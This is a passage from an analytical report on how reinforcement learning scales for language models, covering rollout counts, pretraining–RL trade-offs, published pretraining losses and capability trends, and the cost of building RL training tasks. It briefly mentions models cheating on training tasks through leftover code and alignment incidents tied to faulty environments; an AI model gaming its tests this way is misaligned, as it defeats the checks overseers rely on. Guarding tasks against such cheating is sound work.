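where Bp is the number of problems per step, n the number of rollouts per problem and M the number of steps. With 32 problems per step, a million rollouts pay for about 3,900 steps if n is 8, but only 61 if n is 512.

Training with a small number of rollouts per problem (n) improved quickly and then stalled, while training with a large n started slowly and kept improving for longer. The best n therefore rose with the compute budget, up to a point. On problems that the starting model solved 30 to 60% of the time, raising n stopped helping beyond 512, although the experiments went up to 2,048. On problems that it solved at most about 6% of the time, the best n was lower, because a very large n used too much of the budget on problems the model still could not solve. The number of problems per step mattered much less than n on the easier set, and about as much as n on the harder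 one.

On the easier set, extra rollouts mainly made the model more reliable, so that it solved more problems in all four of four tries. On the harder set, they increased the number of problems it solved at least once in four tries. This makes sense because GRPO needs a successful rollout in the group to learn from. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, most groups of eight rollouts contain no success, compared with only 0.6% of groups of 512. Some of the pass@k studies that found no new abilities after RL may have used groups too small to include rare solutions.

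Updates that helped the model solve some problems also made it worse at others. As a result, its pass rate fell to near zero on some problems that it had solved at least 30% of the time at the start. Larger groups spread the improvement more evenly across problems.

The useful amount of compute depended on the number of problems. With 6,000 problems, performance kept improving up to 512 rollouts per problem. With 500 problems, 256 was best, and 512 led to overfitting. Cheng and colleagues compare this to pretraining, where a larger model needs more text to be worth the extra compute. More RL compute likewise needs more tasks, unless the existing set is already large enough.

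### How pretraining changes the return to RL

All of these experiments started from finished base models. Shen and colleagues, whose chess models also helped to show what RL changes, varied pretraining and RL together. They ran 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length, followed each with RL on chess puzzles, and fitted the pass rate with

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL the RL compute. C_ref is a reference amount of RL compute, fixed at 1e20 FLOP. The first term, f, gives the pass rate at C_ref, and g gives the gain from each further tenfold increase in RL compute.

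Pretraining loss predicted performance after RL very well. On puzzles of intermediate difficulty, the fit for the first term was

f(L) = 0.031 + 130 × e^(−12.85 L)

This gives a pass rate after RL of 24.2% for a model with a loss of 0.50 and 30.3% for one with a loss of 0.48. A rougher fit for the same puzzles gives 10.4% and 12.6% before RL, so the gap between the two models grows from about 2 points to about 6. The slope g also increased with pretraining, mostly with the number of tokens and less with model size. Models that had seen more games improved faster during RL and ended at a higher level.

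Shen and colleagues then used the law to find the best way to split a compute budget between pretraining and RL. As the total budget grew, RL's best share rose from about 20%, for a model with 50 million parameters, to 28%, for one with 680 million. In the actual runs with a 20-million-parameter model, it rose from 5% to 32%. Extra RL cannot make up for a weak base model, but once the base model is good, more pretraining helps less and additional compute is better used for RL. Splits close to the best one score almost as well.

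The law predicted individual runs left out of the fit with a typical error of 2 percentage points. Leaving out every run of the 680-million-parameter model raised the error on those runs to nearly 5 points, and that model was only 3.4 times as large as the next one down. Applying the same percentages to frontier models would be a far larger extrapolation. SemiAnalysis's estimates for the leading labs do agree with the direction of the result, showing a rising share for post-training and RL.

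The general pattern did hold outside chess. Shen and colleagues pretrained a one-billion-parameter language model on math-heavy text, saved versions after 10 to 200 billion tokens, and ran RL on each. The versions with more pretraining reached a higher level and improved faster. If frontier models behave the same way, better pretraining increases the gain from each unit of RL compute, and slower progress in pretraining would also reduce the gains from RL.

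### Extending a straight line too far

The chess law is log-linear, but Shen and colleagues describe this as a local approximation and warn that it does not imply unlimited improvement. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares straight lines with S-curves on RL training data and finds that both fit with an average R² above 0.99. Forecasts from either were reliable on mathematics up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but varied more on coding and planning.

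An S-curve is nearly straight in the middle, so a good fit there does not show which shape is right. The longest ScaleRL run makes a useful example, again assuming a start of 25%. At Cmid, the slope of the curve is B × ln 10 × (A − R0)/4, or 38.7 points per tenfold increase in compute. A straight line with that slope gives:

| GPU-hours | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 10,909 | 44.8% | 44.8% |
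| 20,000 | 54.1% | 54.9% |
| 50,000 | 61.7% | 70.3% |
| 100,000 | 63.6% | 82.0% |
| 300,000 | 64.4% | 100.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 64.5% | 120.6% |

The two differ by less than a point after compute almost doubles. After a further fifteenfold increase, the line is above 100%, which is an impossible score. The line Ord drew through OpenAI's AIME results would also pass 100% if extended to about six times more compute than the chart covers.

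Fitting a curve with a ceiling does not always give a reliable estimate of that ceiling. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law to the 100,000-hour run. When they used data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, the estimated ceiling was 100%. When they started from 5,000 hours instead, it was 74%, while the real run leveled off near 65%. The S-curve gave 64.5% in both cases, but the pass rate was already close to its limit halfway through the run, which made the ceiling easier to estimate. Shen and colleagues could estimate ceilings only for their 20-million-parameter models, and thought larger ones would need roughly ten times more RL compute per run. A lab that is still on the steep part of its curve cannot tell from the curve alone how much further it will rise.

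### A forecast 100 times beyond the data

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind got much further by measuring performance differently. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), they trained small neural networks on two video games, Starpilot (a space shooter) and Craftax (a game of survival and exploration). The networks were not language models and had no pretraining, so the results are only indirectly relevant to frontier RL.

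In both Starpilot and Craftax, the best model size for a given amount of compute grew roughly as compute to the power 0.44. With ten times the compute, the best network used about 2.7 times as much compute per frame and trained on about 3.7 times as many frames. The best batch size grew about 2.5-fold in Starpilot and 1.8-fold in Craftax, while the best learning rate hardly changed. When Zheng and colleagues tested the model size rule at ten times the compute used to fit it, it overestimated the best size by 31% in Starpilot and 3% in Craftax, but neither error reduced performance much.

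Ordinary game scores were hard to extrapolate, so the group calculated Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. They compared every pair of trained agents on the same game levels and counted the higher score as a win. Each tenfold increase in compute raised ratings by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. A 241-point lead means winning about 80% of the time.

They then trained agents with 100 times more compute than any agent in the data used for the forecast. In both games, the agents' ratings were about 80 points lower than predicted. This is equivalent to misjudging the required compute by a little more than a factor of two, which is a small error for a 100-fold extrapolation. But both forecasts were too high, which could be an early sign of flattening. The Craftax agent scored 54% of the maximum, compared with 20.6% for the best earlier published result, but it had played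 more than 30 times as many frames as the earlier agent.

Progress was less regular over smaller ranges of compute. In Craftax, a larger network fell behind a smaller one as compute increased, then later regained the lead. During this period, the agents were learning to enter a dungeon, which earned more reward than fighting, and were abandoning fighting at the same time. Swapping one skill for the other required no extra network capacity, and the smaller network could train on more gameplay with the same compute. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a smooth scaling law may not exist for every environment.

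### How S-curves add up to steady progress

Elo ratings and METR's time horizon have no maximum, which helps explain how RL performance can level off on every fixed set of tasks while models keep improving at a steady rate.

METR's success curve is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), for a task of length t and a time horizon of h. Suppose that the horizon grows as a power of compute, h = aC^γ. For tasks of one fixed length, the chance of success is then

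P = 1 / (1 + (Cmid/C)^(βγ)), with Cmid = (t/a)^(1/γ)

This is the ScaleRL formula with R0 = 0, A = 1 and B = βγ. Steady growth in the horizon therefore implies an S-curve for every task length, with the curves for longer tasks starting later. If β and γ are both 1 and the model begins with a one-hour horizon:

| Compute | 1-hour tasks | 10-hour tasks | 100-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 50% | 9% | 1% |
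| 10 times | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 100 times | 99% | 91% | 50% |

The time horizon grew tenfold twice, but scores on one-hour tasks rose by 41 points the first time and 8 the second. Someone who tested only those tasks might wrongly conclude that progress was ending.

The ceiling in this example is 100%, whereas ScaleRL's ceilings were between about 60 and 70%, so the match is not exact. Some problems stayed out of reach however long training went on. To keep up a steady trend, labs also have to raise the ceiling, which they can do with each new generation by changing the base model, the algorithm, the length of rollouts and the training tasks. The overall trend can then continue even though each run levels off. METR's trend includes the effect of all those changes, so it is poor evidence about what would happen if a lab increased only RL compute. Further improvements and useful new tasks may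 also become harder to find, which experiments on a fixed setup cannot measure.

### What small open models can tell us

These experiments used far less compute than a 1e26 FLOP training run. ScaleRL's longest run used about as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's, on newer chips. Even at 30% of peak 16-bit speed, that is about 3e23 FLOP, several hundred times less. RL compute in the Qwen2.5 and chess experiments reached only about 1e20 FLOP.

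RL methods that work at one model size can fail at another. Chen, Gao and Wu (2026), in *CoScale-RL*, tried ScaleRL's main techniques on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. RL raised accuracy from 2.5% to 5.8% on one set of mathematics problems and from 2.3% to 4.0% on another, but changed it little on a third and lowered it on a fourth. They got better results by first training the model on several worked solutions to each problem, which made more problems solvable, and then using more rollouts in RL. The main obstacle for such a weak model was the lack of successes to reinforce, which a frontier model faces only on much harder tasks.

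Findings that recur across different models are more likely to carry over. Stronger base models gained more from RL in the ScaleRL, Qwen2.5 and chess experiments, though the advantage of size leveled off in the Qwen2.5 experiments. Tan et al. and Cheng et al. both found that training on a small set of problems eventually leads to overfitting. These results help in judging which inputs a lab will need.

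The fitted numbers transfer much less well to other settings. Tan and colleagues caution that their coefficients depend on the test problems, and the ScaleRL ceilings change with the model and the software. Nobody can use these numbers to calculate how much the next tenfold increase in RL compute will improve a frontier model.

The type of task may be an even bigger limitation of these experiments than model size. Most reward one short answer that a program can check. Agent training involves many turns of acting and reading the results, and an attempt can take hours. Khatri and colleagues leave RL on such tasks to future work. Long attempts use more compute, so a given amount of compute allows fewer of them, but a single long task can also exercise many more skills than a mathematics problem. The returns on agent tasks could therefore be better or worse than in these experiments.

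## How much of the progress since 2024 came from reinforcement learning

In an experiment, researchers can raise RL compute while keeping the same base model. Frontier labs change pretraining, RL, other post-training and reasoning time together, so a new model's scores reflect all four. Forecasters need to estimate how much each contributed before they extend the trend. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If RL produced all of that gain and its contribution halved, progress would slow to 7 points a year. If RL produced only half and better pretraining produced the rest, halving RL's contribution would slow progress to 10.5 points a year.

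Until November 2026, outsiders could do little to separate RL's contribution from pretraining's, because labs kept their pretraining losses secret. Then, in a debate over whether labs should use loss to set limits on AI development, Pachocki published OpenAI's losses back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan replied with Anthropic's back to Claude 1. RL does not affect these losses, so they also help outsiders estimate how much of the progress came from each.

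### Equal losses, unequal scores

In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the switch to reasoning models, except in GPT-4.5, a larger model. He notes that loss on OpenAI's own code changed little for almost three years after GPT-4's release in March 2023, with GPT-5.2 still close to GPT-4. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). At 0.91, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 40%, compared with 37% at 0.99.

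Kaplan compared losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index. 机器之心 gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

*Anthropic の研究* (2026), oaoage's Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, explains that each company uses its own code for the test, so a Claude loss can't be compared with a GPT loss.

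GPT-4o and o3 predict code about equally well, but o3 scored 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of that gain to RL. By contrast, OpenAI improved GPT-4.5's pretraining but did not train it to reason at length. It scored 10 points above GPT-4o and 12 points below o3.

The three Claude models came out over eight months with no change in loss, and the score rose by 10.5 points, or almost 16 a year. The best ECI score across the industry was rising about as fast. The two indexes use different tests, but their scores for o1 and o3 agree to within about two points. The score rose 2.9 points with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which had no extended reasoning mode, and another 7.6 with 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first model to have one.

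Equal loss rules out better code prediction as the cause of these gaps, but it leaves causes other than RL, the most important being longer reasoning. o3 may write thousands of tokens before it answers, while GPT-4o starts answering immediately, so the 22 points reflect both RL and inference compute. Testing o3 with its reasoning cut short would show how much of the lead remains without the extra tokens, but Anthropic tested OpenAI's models at their public settings. Epoch AI found it just as difficult to separate these effects across the industry, because heavier RL, more inference compute and longer reasoning all arrived together.

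Equal loss also does not prove that the base models were equally good. If a lab added mathematics to its pretraining text, the loss on code might hardly change, while RL on mathematics became more productive. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also lists ordinary choices that can raise the loss without harming the finished model, such as how quickly the lab shrinks its parameter adjustments near the end of pretraining and how the test text is formatted. Labs also improved their supervised fine-tuning during these months. Still, some combination of RL, other post-training and longer reasoning very probably produced most of what both companies gained between mid-2024 and early 2025.

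### The fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026

OpenAI's pretraining began to improve quickly with GPT-5.3. GPT-6.2 Astra reached a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model reached 0.732 in November. Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the losses, leaving out the unreleased model. In their fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR's range for the speed-up is about 4 to 10 times.

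Capability scores did not rise faster when loss began to fall faster. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the AECI score rose by 10 points. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.141, which at the same ratio would add 50 points before counting any improvement in RL. But GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, only 27 points above o3. OpenAI took 19 months to make that gain, a rate of 17 points a year, compared with 24 points a year between GPT-4o and o3, when loss barely changed.

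On December 5, METR's researchers proposed an explanation for the gap between the loss and the capability measures of OpenAI's models, in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss tests one prediction at a time, and Pachocki points out that reasoning in writing does not lower it, whereas benchmarks usually let a model reason before it answers. So if OpenAI's models gained mostly from better use of tokens in 2024 and 2025, and mostly from better pretraining in 2026, the capability index could keep rising on the same trend while the loss turned sharply downward.

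Alternatively, the sharp fall may be partly a measurement artifact, as Ord suspects. OpenAI admits that its test set is small. The set also consists of code, which newer models have had more training on, so their loss on it could fall faster than their loss on text in general. Ivanov tested this on open models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measuring their losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture. The three losses correlated strongly, and the choice of text made little difference to his results. This suggests that using code doesn't distort the results much in general, but OpenAI's own test set could still be a problem. If OpenAI's models wrote some of the code in it, for example, later models trained on similar output would predict it unusually well.

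OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o, which could distort the earlier part of the chart. If the new tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for the same text, each token covers more text, so the loss per token rises by about 5% even when the model predicts the text equally well. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be equivalent to 0.859 on GPT-4's scale. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the chart understates the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The change would not affect comparisons among GPT-4o, o1 and o3, and it could not have caused the fall in 2026.

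The losses of Anthropic's models provide a partial check on OpenAI's sevenfold speed-up. Loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 (0.313) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 (0.279). It fell by 0.043 a year, about 2.4 times as fast, between Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 (0.250) and an unreleased model in November (0.225). Part of this increase comes from comparing a released model with an unreleased one. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, the best released model, the rate is only about 0.022 a year. A speed-up as large as sevenfold therefore looks specific to OpenAI, whether it comes from the company's research or from its test.

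In *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) offers an explanation based on OpenAI's history. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI could apply the accumulated ideas at once and use computing capacity it had not yet put into larger pretraining runs. gw does not claim this is definitely true, but treats it as the default explanation unless someone offers a better one.

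If gw is right, the 2026 rate includes a one-time catch-up. The loss fell by an average of 0.041 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, a period that includes both the stall and the recovery. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in under three months at the 2026 rate and in about nine months at the average rate. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

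### Estimates of the share outside pretraining

The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, while Epoch AI found a rise of 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The simplest estimate attributes the difference to RL, which gives it 8 of the 14 points, or 57%. The true share could be lower, because labs put their best work of every kind into reasoning models, or higher, because models without reasoning go through RL too.

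Ivanov's estimate uses pretraining loss directly. He took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and measured the loss of each one's base model on text newer than its training data. He adjusted for differences between tokenizers and fitted

ECI = a + b × loss + c × date

Here c, the yearly gain among models with equal loss, was 6.9 points (interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so gains at equal loss were 52% of that rate (interval 35% to 75%).

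The 52% covers everything that raises scores without lowering loss, including longer reasoning and imitation of stronger closed models' answers. Developers of open models may rely on imitation more than frontier labs do. Ivanov's sample also starts after the first reasoning models, so it leaves out the initial jump from GPT-4o to o1. He is unsure whether the result applies to closed frontier models.

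In Anthropic's 2026 figures, an unreleased model from August and Fable 5.2, released in November, had almost the same pretraining loss (0.238 and 0.237), but the AECI score rose from 175.8 to 179.4, or 1.2 points a month. Between Fable 5 in June and a different unreleased model in November, the score rose from 169.9 to 186.3, or 3.3 points a month, while loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a rough estimate that a little over a third of the progress at the frontier came from outside pretraining. Fitting Ivanov's formula to all seven Claude models with published figures from those months gives about a third.

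Small errors in the scores would change this a lot. One reader, replying to Lifland (2026) in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, points out that an Anthropic document puts Mythos 5.2 at 177.1, which is 2.3 points below Kaplan's figure for Fable 5.2, a model Anthropic released alongside it. The reader suspects the tests were weighted differently. A 2.3-point error in one score would be more than half of the 3.6-point gain from August to November. The models also differ in size.

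The estimates suggest that gains outside pretraining supplied nearly all progress in 2024 and early 2025, but perhaps only a third to a half more recently. A forecaster who attributed all progress in 2026 to RL would probably overstate its contribution by a factor of two or three. It would also be a mistake to conclude from the 2024 comparisons that pretraining no longer matters.

### The break in the ECI trend

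Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster that October. Both dates are close to o1's release in September, and this kind of trend fitting can't identify the exact month of a change. But Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, so progress may not have sped up on every kind of task.

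The forum writer nostalgebraist looked at each company's best models separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page with additions as late as November 2026, and found that the 2024 break was an acceleration at OpenAI. OpenAI then led the field for a while, so its trend and the industry's became nearly the same. Anthropic's models show no speed-up in 2024. Theirs came in late 2025 and was also about twofold, with a roughly straight trend before and after it. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company's break, so after its own it caught up and took the lead.

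Many people attribute OpenAI's speed-up to RL on long reasoning and Anthropic's to coding agents that help with AI research. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may also have come from scaling up RL, a year later. Each company's pace doubled only once. If AI assistance had caused a new acceleration on top of the first, the industry's pace might have quadrupled.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. A late RL scale-up would have increased Anthropic's rate of progress once, with no reason to expect further increases. If AI assistance is the cause, better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, and the rate could keep rising.

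OpenAI's data provide some support for nostalgebraist's view. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that if coding agents had doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should have benefited visibly too, since its models are not far behind. OpenAI researchers' use of coding tools and tokens rose about tenfold after July 2026, and lines of code per contributor rose about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher has almost leveled off. That could mean that agents mostly produce code that adds little to research. It could also mean that the supply of chips limits the number of experiments, in which case agents might still help researchers choose better ones.

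The loss figures complicate nostalgebraist's argument. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet improved at almost 16 points a year with no change in pretraining loss, so Anthropic was already making large gains after pretraining by early 2025. A late RL scale-up would have had to add to those gains. Better pretraining also contributed by April 2026, when Mythos Preview reached a loss of 0.250, compared with 0.279 for 3.7 Sonnet. That could help explain why the faster pace continued, but Anthropic released Mythos Preview too late to have caused a break in public models' scores in late 2025.

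Another forum writer, dprkay (2026), tried other fits to the AECI chart from METR's Anthropic assessment in *dprkay's Shortform*. METR had rejected a single jump with no change in slope. A jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fit the data quite well. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to learn to use Mythos Preview raised the ratio to 1.69. dprkay guesses that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has recently approached double. Growth in the number of researchers could explain part of the change, and some of it may be noise because the error bars are so wide.

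METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. This weakens nostalgebraist's explanation only if the RL scale-up required total compute to grow faster. A company can also scale up RL by moving compute from pretraining, as SemiAnalysis estimates OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Monthly figures for Anthropic's RL compute in 2025 would help settle the question, but the company has not released them.

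RL could explain most of the break in late 2025, when agents were weaker, and AI assistance could explain some of the later steepening. dprkay expects better research methods to take three to six months longer to improve models through pretraining than through post-training. If so, much of the effect of 2026's coding agents on pretraining has yet to appear in released models.

### How pretraining and RL build on each other

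Even complete records from the labs would not give a single correct share for RL, because each stage changes what the other is worth. Raschka describes pretraining as supplying knowledge and post-training as letting the model use it. The pass rates from the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues show what this does to the accounting:

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker base model (loss 0.50) | 10.4% | 24.2% |
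| Better base model (loss 0.48) | 12.6% | 30.3% |

The better model with RL scores 19.9 points higher than the weaker model without it. If a lab adds RL to the weaker model and then improves the pretraining, RL accounts for 13.8 points, or 69% of the gain. If the lab improves the pretraining first, RL accounts for 17.7 points, or 89%. The 3.9-point difference is a gain that appears only when the lab does both. Estimates based on fixed loss, such as Ivanov's, have the same ambiguity, since some of the gain they attribute to post-training may depend on how good the base models already were.

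The same interaction means that OpenAI may not yet have gotten the full benefit of its better 2026 base models, because it has had less time to learn how to train them with RL.

RL can also improve the next round of pretraining. A lab can have a reasoning model solve large numbers of problems, keep the solutions that pass a check, and add them to the pretraining data for its next base model. Kaplan counts such synthetic data among the main uses of compute. If the new base model predicts code better, the gain appears as lower pretraining loss, even though an RL-trained model wrote the text. Labs can also train smaller models on a larger model's outputs. dprkay suspects this explains part of the recent gains in the Opus models, which have been improving by almost 35 AECI points a year, faster than the larger Mythos models.

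RL-trained agents now contribute ideas as well as text. For example, Codex helped produce pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the lowest loss of OpenAI's released models. Some of the 2026 fall in loss may therefore be an indirect result of earlier RL, and comparing models at equal loss would not detect this effect.

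## Whether labs can make enough varied training tasks

RL compute is useful only if a lab has tasks that the model sometimes completes and sometimes fails. For pretraining, labs could use text that people had already written. No comparable stock of RL tasks exists, so someone has to build most of them, each with a workspace and a way to score the result.

### Building a software task

Researchers at the Chinese company Xiaomi and several universities had AI agents build 5,545 programming tasks from existing open-source software (Ye, Li and colleagues, *CodeMidas*, 2026). Each task consists of a codebase with a piece missing, written instructions, and tests that the model in training cannot see.

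Suppose the codebase is a calendar program that works out the dates of repeating events. An agent deletes the code for this feature, adjusts the rest of the project to match, and keeps the original as a reference solution. The instructions state what the feature must do, such as which dates to print for "every second Tuesday" and what type of error to raise for an impossible rule, but not how to do it. An agent writes the tests by running the original code on many inputs and recording the results. It then removes any test that checks something the instructions don't specify, such as the exact wording of an error message.

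Ye and colleagues then check each task for flaws. They run the tests in six fresh copies of the workspace. The tests must fail in the two copies where the feature is missing and pass in the four where the original code has been restored. One agent searches for leftovers, such as a compiled copy of the deleted code, that would let a model cheat. Another attempts the task four times, and a reviewer looks for wrong solutions that passed and correct ones that failed. Finally, a strong model makes several attempts, and the researchers keep the task only if some succeed and others fail.

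The surviving tasks are fairly small, with a median solution of 142 changed lines, but training Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 on them raised its pass rate from 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE, a test of software repairs, and from 63.7% to 72.2% on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Scores also rose as the number of tasks grew from 1,000 to 3,000 to 5,545. However, training on 3,000 filtered tasks gave better results than training on about 8,000 unfiltered ones on all three tests used in that comparison, so the number of tasks alone is a poor measure of their usefulness.

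### Who builds environments, and how many labs have

For Epoch AI's *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI labs and environment startups. Labs build some environments themselves and buy others from startups or from companies such as Mercor and Surge, which used to sell mostly human-labeled data. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), Kourabi and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis count more than 35 specialized startups, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees. The larger suppliers still dominate, and four US companies have more than 75% of the market according to an industry count cited by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

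Investors are funding more capacity to make training tasks. Bespoke Labs, one of the startups, raised $40 million in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). In October, Plato raised $16 million to build simulated workplaces (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

Most of the people Barber and Denain asked about prices said a task costs $200 to $2,000, with $20,000 possible but rare. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost $300,000. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, so at 300 tasks the Slack copy adds $1,000 to the cost of each. A lab that wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much.

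Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, according to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's December post, which also connects some recent alignment incidents with faulty environments. A coding environment often contains a single task, while a copy of Excel may contain hundreds, so thousands of environments could hold anywhere from several thousand tasks to several hundred thousand. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

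Barber and Denain's interviewees said the hard part was managing more and more task builders without letting quality fall. One lab researcher complained that many suppliers use AI to hastily make a buggy copy of a website, which is useless for training. Money does not seem to be the main constraint. In a September 2025 report cited by Barber and Denain, The Information said Anthropic was considering a budget of more than $1 billion for environments over the next year. That is large for this industry but small next to the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on research compute in 2026.

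### The price of a task and the compute spent on it

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that labs should pay more for each task because they will spend so much compute on it. Their company, Mechanize, sells environments, so it benefits if labs agree. Their estimate assumes attempts of 500,000 tokens, a price of $15 per million tokens, and 64 attempts per task:

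500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 = $480

If the lab uses the task five times across its experiments and final runs, the total is $2,400. In mid-2025, when attempts averaged about 100,000 tokens, the same calculation gave a total of $480. Greenblatt objected that the prices customers pay could easily be three times what the compute costs a lab, which would reduce the $2,400 to $800.

Whether an expensive task is worth buying depends on how many of the cheap ones are useless. Let b be the price of a task, c the compute spent on it, and q the share of tasks that teach the model something. The cost of each useful task is then

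(b + c) / q

Suppose half of all $200 tasks are useful, compared with 90% of $1,000 tasks:

| Compute per task | Cost per useful task, buying at $200 | Cost per useful task, buying at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $480 | $1,360 | $1,644 |
| $800 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| $2,400 | $5,200 | $3,778 |

As attempts get longer, the better tasks become the cheaper choice, as Erdil and colleagues say. But labs can test tasks before training on them. If eight trial attempts per task, costing $60, identified every useless task, the lab would spend the $2,400 only on good ones. Each useful task would then cost $2,920 from the cheap supplier and $3,578 from the expensive one. Paying for quality therefore makes most sense when screening misses the flaws.

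Erdil and colleagues predicted in August 2025 that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Barber and Denain's interviewees reported lower typical prices. Greenblatt expected labs to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on RL compute, because chip purchases already run on an industrial scale and task building does not.

### Why variety matters as well as number

Training uses up tasks as the model learns to pass them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Several wanted the model to succeed on a task at least 2 or 3% of the time at the start of training. At 2%, a group of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of including at least one success.

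For some skills, a program can keep making harder tasks. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes 400 hand-built environments, each a program that generates problems and checks the answers. In one, the model sorts lists of numbers. When it gets at least 90% of the hardest current lists right, the program starts producing harder ones. When the lists stayed within a fixed, easy range, the model eventually solved them all and stopped learning.

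A single environment can generate unlimited problems, but they may all be of one kind, such as sorting. Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of their environments and tested them on 50 others. All four models did better on the unseen environments with each larger training collection. Since one environment was enough to supply any number of problems, the gain came from variety.

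They also continued training the small model from Nvidia's ProRL project, which had stopped improving on its original training problems. Another 3,600 hours of H100 time on those problems raised its average score on six benchmarks by 0.49 points. Training on the 400 new environments raised it by 3.37 points in about 1,100 hours, or 22 times as much per hour. The new environments were both more varied and adjustable in difficulty, so the comparison can't separate those two effects, but it does show that a lab gains little from more training on tasks a model has stopped learning from.

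Other experiments support the same conclusion, though less strongly. In *Forge* (2026), a model trained on ten kinds of optimization problem scored 53.6 on unfamiliar benchmarks, while one trained on three kinds, with 3.3 times as much data per kind, scored 53.0. The 0.6-point difference could easily be noise. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training on 20,000 synthetic ones spread over four kinds of exercise. The smaller synthetic set led to better mathematics scores and a higher pass@10 in programming.

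A narrow set of tasks can also teach habits that work only in training. Agents act through a harness, the software that passes their commands to the workspace and returns the results. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that developers often add tasks and environments but keep the same harness, so a model may come to depend on that harness's particular commands. This need not be a serious problem in coding. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) found that one pass over just 1,700 expert-built tasks improved results on all six outside benchmarks it tried, under three harnesses. One benchmark's tasks lasted several hours, far longer than any in the training set.

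All six benchmarks tested agents on related technical work, however, so they provide little evidence of how many kinds of task a lab needs to cover the rest of the economy. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025), a survey of the field, also warns that simply adding more diverse environments brings diminishing returns.

### Ways to expand the supply

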